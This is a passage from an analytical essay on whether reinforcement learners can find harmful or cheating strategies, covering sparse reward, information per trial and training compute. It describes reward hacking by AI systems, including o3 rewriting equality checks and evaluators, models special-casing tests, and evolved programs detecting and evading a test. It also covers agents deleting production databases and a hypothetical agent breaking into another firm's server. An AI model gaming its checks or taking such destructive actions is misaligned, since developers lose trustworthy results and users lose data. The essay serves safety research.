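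When a policy has more than two options, a mediocre one can slow it from learning the best. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options, in which the policy starts with a 94 per cent chance of choosing the worst. If the best option starts at 5 per cent and the mediocre one at 1 per cent, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates. If the best starts at 1 per cent and the mediocre one at 5 per cent, the policy first moves towards the mediocre option and needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

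The delay can be worse when a task takes several steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a task in which the policy's preference for the right action in one state keeps falling until the learner has made enough progress in an earlier state.

Honest repair earns the software agent a moderate reward. An agent that spends half a trial probing another firm's server without success has less time to fix faults, so it scores below average. Training then makes the first steps of a break-in less likely, and a strategy that started at one in a million becomes even rarer. This protection comes from the reward for honest work rather than from the length of the break-in, so it disappears on tasks where honest work earns nothing.

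The delay also depends on the update rule. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, attribute it to below-average actions, which can reinforce a bad policy and at first make the best action even less likely. Their alternative weights each update by the action's advantage and by how improbable the action was. For single-choice tasks, they prove a bound on the escape time that grows with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio (about 9 for a ratio of 10,000). They also found faster recovery in a neural network experiment, although a counterexample shows that the theory doesn't cover every network. A better rule could therefore remove much of the plateau, but it can't help before the first success.

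### One bit per trial

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question, whether the trial took ten actions or ten million. It carries a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. Otherwise the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At $p$ = 1 in 10,000 this is about 0.0015 bits, so a learner needs nearly 700 trials to get one bit.

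Thinking Machines explain why the rest of the trial doesn't help. The policy-gradient update is a direction multiplied by the advantage. The direction depends on what the policy did, and only the advantage depends on the reward. A policy that never earns reward always has an advantage of zero, so it learns nothing. In one of their experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so the rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. When they froze the model's 8 billion or so original parameters and trained a small add-on with 3 million, it learned as well as the full network did, as one would expect if the rewards carried little information.

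Toby Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, gaining at most about 16 bits of information per token early on and perhaps 3 bits later. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce more than 10,000 tokens, or perhaps a million on long tasks, before it receives one bit of information. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining. He adds that these figures are upper limits, that partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, and that some bits are far more useful than others.

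In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that developers must scale up reinforcement learning 10,000-fold to get the same improvement as letting a model use 100 times as much computation per answer. Epoch AI responds in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data behind such estimates are limited.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, replies most directly to the argument about bits. Reinforcement learning often improves a language model markedly in as few as ten updates, which should be impossible if only bits per token mattered. The essay argues that pretraining supplies a great many bits about predicting text, most of them irrelevant to any given task, whereas every bit of reward concerns success at that task. Those few bits can have a large effect because the model needs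 only a small change. The essay accepts that this works only on a model that is already strong; a network could not learn a language just from being told whether whole essays were good.

This reply is not reassuring when rewards are misspecified. The essay explicitly assumes a perfect reward, and if the reward is wrong, the same few bits measure success at the wrong thing. A learner also needs few bits to pick up a bad habit. Singling out a behaviour that the policy already shows once in 10,000 trials takes about 13 bits, because $2^{13}$ is roughly 8,000. The cap on information restricts how much a learner can pick up overall, but it gives much less protection against any one short cheat.

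### From Montezuma's Revenge to Minecraft

The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was the standard example of how sparse reward affects a learner that starts with no prior knowledge. Early DQN agents scored close to zero, and novelty bonuses raised scores only into the thousands. Go-Explore later made much more progress by keeping an archive of situations it had reached, returning to a promising one and exploring from there. The original version returned by restoring a saved game state, which required a simulator that could be reset to that state.

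Getting a diamond in Minecraft is a harder test. The player explores a randomly generated world and must first make a series of tools, from a wooden pickaxe to an iron one. Experienced people need about 20 minutes. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 on this task without human examples. Its world model learns to predict what the agent will see and what reward it will get. The agent then practises on imagined sequences 16 steps long, while another network estimates the reward beyond them.

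The agent chose from 25 actions, and a trial lasted up to 36,000 steps, or half an hour of play. In all ten training runs, it found a diamond within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of play at 20 steps per second (the paper gives about 100 days). Each run took nine days on one graphics processor. PPO and two other standard algorithms reached the iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

This seems to weaken the argument that weak learners are harmless. Even if a blind learner choosing among 25 actions could start a fresh attempt at every one of those 100 million steps, it could expect to hit a specific sequence only if the sequence were shorter than six actions. DreamerV3 completed a task that takes people thousands of steps, partly because it learns from everything it observes. When the researchers switched off different sources of learning, they found that performance depended mostly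 on training the world model to reconstruct its observations, and much less on reward. Thinking Machines also note that the limit of one bit per trial may apply only to policy gradients, since an algorithm that builds a world model could extract more.

But intermediate rewards helped DreamerV3 learn. The paper calls its rewards sparse, yet the agent earned a point for each of 12 milestones, beginning with a log and a plank and ending with the diamond. The longest stretch without reward was therefore much shorter than the whole task.

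The researchers also had to change the game. Normally, a player breaks a block by holding down a button for hundreds of steps. For a policy that picks among 25 actions at random, they put the chance of doing this for 400 steps at $10^{-560}$, so they made blocks break within a few steps. The system could learn a long strategy with rewards along the way, but it couldn't be expected to discover even one long, exact and unrewarded sequence inside it. (A successor, Dreamer 4, as *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes, learned from recorded play without interacting with the game at all.)

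### Trials in the real world

DreamerV3 practised in 64 copies of Minecraft at once, and dying ended only the current trial. An agent that learns by acting on real systems has neither advantage.

The simplest obstacle is elapsed time. If each command took a second, 100 million steps would take more than three years. If each trial took an hour, 5.3 million trials would take about 600 years, or seven months with a thousand agents working in parallel. A developer can pay to run parallel trials on copies of its own software, but not on the other firm's live server, because there is only one.

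The agent also cannot reset that server. If a failed attempt prompts an administrator to repair the flaw, the next attempt will be harder. The calculations so far assume that the chance of success stays the same until the agent succeeds.

The third difference is that people notice failures and stop them. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and that each failed attempt gets the agent shut down with probability $q$. As a rough illustration, the chance that it ever succeeds is

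$$\frac{p}{p + q(1-p)}$$

If each attempt has probability $p$ of succeeding and $q$ of being detected, detection limits the agent to about $1/q$ attempts, however much compute the developer has. With $p$ = 1 in a million and $q$ = 1 in 100, the agent gets about a hundred attempts, and its chance of succeeding before someone stops it is about 1 in 10,000.

The chance to notice an agent's failures while it learns is perhaps the most robust protection in the argument, because it doesn't depend on the price of computation. It works only if someone is watching and the failures are visible and harmless enough to survive. It also applies only when the agent practices on the real target. If developers train the agent on realistic simulated networks, it can fail there millions of times unnoticed and then need only a few attempts on real ones.

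### Rewards along the way

Developers want to avoid sparse reward because if the software agent never completes a repair, it never improves, and the money spent training it is wasted. They usually respond with reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for progress. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the effective horizon could predict how such changes affect learning in their benchmark tasks.

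Each extra reward is another proxy, and even simple ones need careful design. DreamerV3 could earn the reward for each milestone only once per trial. Without that rule, an agent could collect a point for every log and never look for a diamond. The researchers also gave it 0.01 for each heart of health restored and took away 0.01 for each heart lost. If they had only rewarded restored health, the agent could have earned points by repeatedly getting hurt and recovering, which is the kind of exploit that weak learners do find.

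Intermediate rewards can also give partial credit for much worse behavior. Suppose the software agent keeps giving up early, so its developers add a small reward for each new source of relevant information it opens. They have documentation and public code in mind, but the agent also earns the reward for finding the other firm's server and for opening the directory with the finished solution.

If clearing each of the six hurdles in the break-in happened to bring some reward, the agent could learn them one at a time. With a one in ten chance of clearing each hurdle, the first successes would take about 60 trials in total instead of a million, not counting the practice needed to make each step reliable. With a one in a thousand chance, they would take about 6,000 instead of $10^{18}$.

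## Misbehaviour that weak learners do find

The argument's second and third premises were that harmful strategies are long and specific, and that they earn nothing until complete. Both premises fail for many exploits that learners have found. Some take only one or two actions. Others are long, but the learner earns something at nearly every step.

### Exploits in games and simulators

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

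The agent circles many times, but it never has to go long without a reward. A boat that steers erratically will hit a target now and then, and each hit gives an immediate reward. The agent can then improve gradually, for example by turning back to the same target, then adding a second target, then adjusting its timing. The second premise may hold here, since the full behaviour takes many actions, but the third does not.

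In other cases the exploit is so short that the learner can find it without any reward for partial progress. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes about evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions and keeps the ones that score best. In 1997 a researcher named Feldt used it to design software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. Solutions scored better if they put less mechanical stress on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked with so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero, which was scored as no stress. The exploit takes only one action, braking extremely hard. Braking slightly too hard presumably made the score worse, so the scores didn't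 guide the search towards the exploit, but random variation reached it anyway.

The same collection describes a program that played five-in-a-row against other students' programs on an unlimited board. It won many games by requesting a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

The Atari game Q\*bert has a short exploit and a long one. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes and earns points for changing their colours. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained networks to play it with an evolution strategy, a type of algorithm from the 1970s. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, plays one game with each copy and moves the network towards the 50 best. It uses only the total score of each game.

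One of the resulting players waits until an enemy is next to it and then jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns the player enough points for an extra life, and the player repeats the trick. This exploit needs only one well-timed jump. Another player completes the first level and then hops around seemingly at random. Because of a bug, the game doesn't move on to the second level, and the score climbs to almost a million, compared with a previous best of about 24,000. Completing a level takes many moves, but each newly coloured cube raises the score, and once the bug has started, almost any hopping seems to work.

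Finding this bug took some luck. The same network scored poorly in 22 of 30 test games, and two other training runs with the same settings averaged less than 17,000 points.

### Tampering with tests

Evolutionary search was exploiting flaws in software tests before language models could program. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by changing their code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Given a faulty sorting program, GenProg made it always return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another experiment, the test scored programs on how closely their output matched target files. One program deleted all the files, and because of how the test was written, it then gave perfect scores to that program and all its competitors.

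More recent cases involve language models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives several examples from OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write fast code, and a scoring program compared the output with the correct answer. The model redefined the equality operator so that the comparison always returned true. In a programming contest, it replaced the evaluator with a function that always reported success. Models earn no reward during METR's tests, so METR takes this behaviour as evidence of what training had reinforced.

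Cheating was more than 43 times as common in one of METR's two sets of tasks as in the other. METR thinks this may be because the models could see the whole scoring function in the set with more cheating, which made it easier to bypass. It also mentions other explanations, including that the tasks in that set were harder.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured how early in a task models cheat. It used programming tasks from *ImpossibleBench* (2025), in which the tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks, each time by adding a special case to its program to satisfy the faulty test. Of the 55 cheats across all models and conditions, 16 were in the first draft, before the model had run any tests, and the median cheat came at the model's fourth turn. But no model passed a task in which two tests contradicted each other,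 since one special case can't satisfy both.

It isn't clear that weaker models cheat less. *ImpossibleBench* found that stronger models generally cheated more, but in Ghosh's study the mid-strength model cheated most. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, passed 5 of 180 impossible tasks, and the weakest, Haiku 5.5, passed 2 of 120.

Weak learners may also miss a short exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight small language models on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The models could edit both the puzzle file and the test file. One 3-billion-parameter model learned to change the target to a number it could already reach. But only two of the eight learned to cheat from reward alone, while the others got better at the puzzle. This fits the earlier point that a reward for honest work can keep a learner away from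 an exploit. Not every flawed proxy makes behaviour worse, either. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) tested nine and found that the true reward fell in five.

### Why the number of exploits matters

There are many ways to cheat on a software task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists several kinds. One of them, tampering with whatever decides correctness, includes changing tests, stored snapshots, assertions and expected outputs. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, adds another kind, in which the program uses a table of memorised answers to the visible tests.

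In the formula for search reach, $d = \ln(NM)/\ln b$, the number of trials $N$ and the number of exploits $M$ appear only as a product. At $b = 18$, a learner with a thousand trials and a million possible exploits therefore reaches about 7 actions, as far as one with a billion trials and a single exploit. With only one exploit to find, a thousand trials would reach 2.4 actions. The additional exploits bring cheats that take three to seven actions within reach, but not a break-in that takes fifty exact steps.

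The formula treats $M$ as fixed, but longer sequences leave more room for variation. Suppose instead that a fixed share $f$ of all sequences works, whatever their length. Then $M = f b^d$, and the average number of successes in $N$ trials is

$$N b^{-d} \times f b^d = Nf$$

If one sequence in a million works, a learner that picks sequences at random needs about a million trials, whether each sequence has five actions or five hundred. The second Q\*bert exploit is a little like this once the bug has started, because many different ways of hopping around earn points.

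A large $M$ also makes patching less effective. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a researcher who wanted simulated creatures to jump and scored them by how high their centre of gravity rose. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then scored the height of whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures evolved into long poles that fell over headfirst and swung their feet into the air. In another project, physicists used evolutionary search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. They corrected their model, but the search found another violation of physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

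Exploits often share a cause, so one patch can remove many of them. GenProg's developers eventually got properly repaired programs after closing enough loopholes. But an agent with a shell and internet access has far more ways to cheat than a program that can only rearrange code.

### Damage from a single command

In the cases so far, the learner had to find behaviour that increases its reward. An agent with broad access can also destroy data with a single command that earns it no reward.

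On 24 April 2026, an AI agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds and a single API call (a request from one program to another). OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage that also affected PocketOS's customers.

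Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing an agent from the software company Replit and had declared a freeze on code changes when the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives.

Plain error explains both cases better than misspecified reward does, because nothing in either account suggests that deleting the data improved a score. The OECD entry says that the PocketOS agent misinterpreted a routine task, and Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* quotes the agent's admission that it had guessed. That admission is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without access to the real cause. Perhaps training that rewards finished tasks makes agents too willing to press on when unsure, but neither case shows this. GenProg's deletion of the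 target files was different, because the deletion produced a perfect score and selection favoured it.

### Harm from trying things out

A learner that explores can cause accidents because it doesn't yet know what its actions do. Researchers call this the problem of safe exploration. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that trial and error may damage the learner or other systems. Their method starts from safe but mediocre behaviour and improves on it cautiously. They tested it on tasks such as parking a car and hovering a helicopter.

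An accident can also do harm without being reinforced. Suppose the software agent has one chance in 10,000 of wiping a disk with any given command, and issues 50 commands per trial. After 200 trials, the chance that it has wiped a disk at least once is about 63 per cent. One deletion is enough to lose the data, whereas an equally unlikely exploit would have to occur many times before training made it common.

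More learning doesn't necessarily solve this. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study learners that are certain to eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they are in, in any environment a computer could simulate. They assume that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward forever. Such a learner can never be sure that it hasn't missed something better, so it has to keep trying everything. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event will then either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the learner eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about. For example, the learner will either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself, and the same result applies to deleting the last backup.

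The theorem doesn't limit how long this will take, and practical learners don't have such a strong guarantee of success, so it is little help in predicting the outcome of a short experiment. It does show that a learner can't both explore everything and avoid every irreversible mistake. The researchers propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. This is safe only if the mentor already knows what to avoid.

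Marklund and colleagues seem to claim the opposite, that random behaviour is benign. They consider "uninformed" policies, which contain no information about the environment or the true reward. Their example is a humanoid robot that is controlled by an untrained network and will probably fall over and stay there. They call this performance "useless but benign" and argue that catastrophe requires extraordinary competence.

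The disagreement is mostly about how much a single action can do. The robot's actions are small joint movements, and it would have to coordinate many of them to hurt anyone. If the same untrained network chose among 18 buttons and one of them deleted the backups, it would take about 18 tries on average to press that button. The coding agent in Marklund and colleagues' electricity grid example is fairly safe when it acts at random because maintainers have to accept its changes. Write access to the live system would remove that protection. Random behaviour is therefore safe only where single actions have small effects or somebody checks them first.

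Marklund and colleagues allow for "small hiccups" and are mainly concerned with catastrophe, where their claim is more plausible. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also suggests that an agent exploring according to a consistent plan could do more harm than one acting at random. But Marklund and colleagues contrast ignorance with extraordinary competence, which leaves out agents like the one at PocketOS. That agent was capable enough to write a valid request to delete the database, which a program typing at random would never have produced, but it failed to recognize that it shouldn't.

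### Small, visible and correctable?

A defender of the argument can accept all these cases and reply that the harms are small, easy to see and easy to correct. The table compares the length of some of the exploits and accidents with the four grades of harm: a spoiled task, local damage, serious harm to outsiders and catastrophe.

| Case | Actions needed | Gain for the agent | Grade of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
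| Boat race | A repeated loop with frequent rewards | Points | Spoiled task |
| Q\*bert, baiting the enemy | One timed jump, repeated | Points | Spoiled task |
| Q\*bert, scoring bug | A whole level, then almost any hops | Points | Spoiled task |
| Special case for a faulty test | One edit | A passed test | Spoiled task |
| GenProg and the target files | One deletion | A perfect score | Local damage |
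| PocketOS | One API call | None | Local damage, with an outage for customers |

In these cases, the length of an exploit doesn't indicate how severe it is. The longest exploit wins points in an old video game, while a single call wiped out a company's records and disrupted other businesses. The game exploits were harmless largely because a game contains nothing valuable to break, so they are poor evidence that weak learners are harmless elsewhere.

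More serious harms do tend to take more steps where people have put obstacles in the way. The break-in involves six hurdles partly because servers have passwords and administrators fix known flaws. One such obstacle was missing at PocketOS, where Tom's Hardware reports that deleting the main database through the cloud provider's interface also wiped the backups. Other serious harms may have few obstacles. Ngo and colleagues imagine a trading system, rewarded for profit, that manipulates the market with deceptive orders and contributes to a flash crash. Placing and cancelling an order takes two actions, and the profit could follow within seconds.

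People who look for these harms can find them. METR considers the cheating it has seen relatively benign and easy to detect, since the models usually describe what they are doing. In Ghosh's study, all 55 cheats came to light when he asked the model for a final report. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52. When Ghosh had Sonnet judge the record of each session, it caught all 55, most of which were its own. A set of fixed rules caught only 27.

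Even a very weak learner can produce hidden misbehaviour. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an experiment by Ofria with small self-copying programs. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The programs evolved to detect the inputs used in the test and stop copying during it. When he made the test inputs match those in the normal environment, the programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so many passed the test. He eventually fixed the problem by tracking each program's ancestry.

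How easily developers can correct the behaviour also varies. When Ghosh told Sonnet not to write special cases for tests, it cheated on 1 of 60 tasks instead of 22. But METR found that similar instructions made almost no difference to o3 on one task. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the head of PocketOS's cloud provider helped to restore data within an hour of getting involved, although a full reconstruction was expected to take weeks.

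The defender has better support for the claim that the rewarded exploits in the table did at most local damage. But the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that one is unlikely enough. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in $n$ independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident only that its probability is below about $3/n$. To show from experience alone that a system meets Buhl and colleagues' yearly threshold of one in ten million, a developer would need about 30 million system-years without a catastrophe.

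## What more compute buys

Developers can buy more trials every year, but for a learner that acts blindly this adds very little reach. Suppose that the number of trials grows fivefold a year, a rate borrowed from Epoch AI's estimate for the compute used to train leading models. Search reach is $\ln N / \ln b$, so multiplying $N$ by five adds

$$\frac{\ln 5}{\ln b}$$

actions a year. The table starts from 5.3 million trials, the number in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run. The last column gives the time until a learner can expect to hit one specific sequence of 50 actions.

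| Chance of the right next step | Branching factor | Reach now | Gain per year | Years until 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 18 | 18 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 80 |
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 22 | 2.3 | 12 |
| 9 in 10 | 1.11 | 147 | 15 | 0 |

The reach of all three learners grows by the same proportion, about 10 per cent in the first year. The informed learner gains more actions because it starts with a longer reach. Reducing the branching factor from 18 to 2, which would come mostly from pretraining, adds as much reach as 30 years of fivefold annual growth in compute.

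The number of trials may grow less than fivefold a year. If the compute needed per trial also doubles every year, because models grow and tasks get longer, the number of trials grows only 2.5-fold and the yearly gains shrink by about 43 per cent. But requiring 50 exact actions may be too strict a test. The six-hurdle break-in takes about $10^{18}$ trials if the chance of clearing each hurdle is one in a thousand. Starting from 5.3 million trials, a developer would reach that number after about 16 years of fivefold annual growth, provided it had somewhere to run them.

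The calculation also assumes that all the extra compute goes into trials. Developers can instead use it for a larger network or longer training, and either can lead to exploits that a weaker learner didn't show.

### Nine flawed rewards

The first systematic measurement of this effect was *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt. They trained learners in four simulated environments. In the first, the learner controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas, during the COVID pandemic. In the third, it gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, it flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

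The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments. Four gave the right goals the wrong weights, four measured a goal by the wrong quantity, and one monitored only part of the road. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, the largest having between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They scored the resulting policies on the true reward.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was there an abrupt shift? |
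|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | No political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
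| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The clearest case involves cars merging onto a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept the self-driving car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed because cars already on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp. But the average commute got much longer because some passengers never arrived.

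It isn't obvious why the smaller networks missed this exploit. The car only has to brake and stay put, which doesn't seem to require a long search or a large network. The length of an exploit therefore doesn't reliably predict which learners will adopt it, even when they all train on the same reward.

Greater capability did no harm in Riverraid when the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving as long and shooting as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points. Avoiding the river's obstacles was the best way to increase both rewards. Even so, some learners found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, which earned a high proxy reward.

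Pan and colleagues checked their results with three other measures of capability:

- **Training steps.** With too little weight on smooth movement in Riverraid, both rewards rose at first, but further training on the proxy then lowered the true reward. The table classes this proxy as harmless, so a flaw that does no damage in one comparison can still do some in another.
- **Action resolution.** The researchers rounded each car's acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer control left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward.
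- **Observation quality.** More COVID testing gave the learner a better picture of infections. Its proxy reward hardly changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

Some of the five failures are arguably mild. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. This counts as a failure only because the researchers took the viewpoint of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. In the COVID case, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The loss in true reward was the political damage from acting before the public could see a reason.

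A designer also couldn't have spotted most of these failures by checking whether the proxy and true rewards usually agree. In the trained policies, the two were still positively correlated in every case except the proxy that replaced commuting time with average speed.

### Model size in language models

More recent experiments on language models have given conflicting results on whether larger models cheat more. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that Python treats as equal to anything. The researchers counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80 per cent of these tests but less than 10 per cent of a complete set. After the same training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters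 hacked in 8 per cent of its attempts, compared with 48 per cent at 7 billion and 65 per cent at 14 billion.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite trend, with less hacking in larger models. Their models received an image with a question and had to answer or refuse. The reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model judged 42.6 per cent of responses to be hacking at 2 billion parameters, 33.2 per cent at 4 billion, 19.1 per cent at 8 billion and 18.3 per cent at 32 billion.

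However, enlarging the model did not make the misspecified reward safe. At 32 billion parameters, 54.9 per cent of responses were still worse than those the model gave before reinforcement learning. Changing the reward helped more than enlarging the model. When the reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer, the 4-billion-parameter model hacked in 16.6 per cent of responses, slightly less often than the 32-billion-parameter model under the original reward.

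*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical prompts, and found that size made almost no difference to how often they earned credit that stronger models rejected. A small language model checked each response against a list of criteria and awarded the reward, and a panel of three stronger models checked its decisions. At every size, the panel rejected about 39 per cent of newly credited criteria early in training, and that share then rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger models still wrote better responses by the panel's standard.

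These results may depend on how much skill the exploit requires. Making an object that equals everything takes some knowledge of Python, which the 1.5-billion-parameter model may not have had, whereas any model can refuse to answer. A larger model is also better at doing the task honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating. This is only a guess, since the experiments also differ in their tasks and definitions of hacking.

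If larger models cheat less because they find the task easier, the benefit could disappear when developers give them harder tasks. In *SpecBench*, coding agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores. But the gap grew with project size, and its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Some of the gap reflects poor engineering rather than cheating, because a program can fail the hidden tests without exploiting the visible ones.

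Other studies count cheating more directly. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models in text games and reports that most cheated more as the games got harder. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Models that almost never cheated on the standard versions cheated more often on harder ones.

### Longer training and larger groups

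Longer training on a flawed reward can first improve a model's behaviour and then make it much worse. In the 14-billion-parameter model that Beigi and colleagues trained, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent around the hundredth update and later fell to 12 per cent. Over the whole run, the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86 per cent. Hacking first reached a quarter of the model's attempts at about update 164. A developer with half the budget would have stopped near the peak and ended up with a better model.

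Learning to cheat a second time took much less training. When the researchers switched to the complete tests after about 180 updates, hacking fell from 40 to 3 per cent of attempts within 80 updates. When they restored the flawed tests, it rose back above 25 per cent in 22 updates. A developer who fixes a reward may therefore see the cheating disappear without returning the model to its original state.

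Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly from examples after pretraining, cheated in 0.6 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had 5.3 million trials of reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9 per cent. The two differ in everything that happened after pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the trials. The comparison also used only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks per model.

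Some cheats on this benchmark were shorter than the honest solution. One task was to extract certain entries from a large log file, which takes about eight commands. OpenAI's o3 used two commands to list the folder, where it found an answer file the graders had left, and copy the answers. Both routes earn the same reward, so a learner with little compute would be more likely to stumble on the cheat.

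Sampling more attempts per problem can also make hacking common earlier in training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, totaling more than 19 million trials. In most of these runs, the model could pass a programming problem either by solving it or by writing its own test function, which the scoring program then used. With up to 64 attempts per problem instead of 16, hacks could make up at least half of the attempts after fewer updates, presumably because a larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack for training to reinforce.

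This doesn't show that larger groups let a model learn to hack in fewer trials, because each update with 64 attempts per problem uses four times as many trials as one with 16. Hacking can therefore take over after fewer updates but more trials. Even so, an average run with the larger model lasted only about 190 updates, usually with 256 attempts each, for a total of roughly 50,000 trials. That is about a hundredth of R1-Zero's number, and it took some 49 hours of graphics processor time.

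Nor did the budget alone determine when hacking took hold. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach the halfway point sooner. They could delay that point by changing only the order of the problems. Reaching it took 96.6 per cent longer, on average, with four orders they chose than with four ordinary ones. Hacking tended to start earlier when the easy problems came first, perhaps because the hard ones were then grouped at the end, where honest solutions were too rare to compete. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) also argues that a vague reward is only part of the explanation and that developers need to study how hacks emerge during training.

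More training does not always produce hacking. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning on about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit produced less hacking than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models, the family they used, tend not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. Deng and colleagues got plenty of hacking from the same family, but in their main environment a single exploit worked on every problem. Training may amplify one exploit that works on every problem much faster than 26 that each work on a few.

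### Many attempts at the same task

Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a model attempt a task many times. If each attempt independently has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$, as with the groups of attempts used in training. If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, this is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts, 63 per cent after 1,000 and more than 99 per cent after 5,000.

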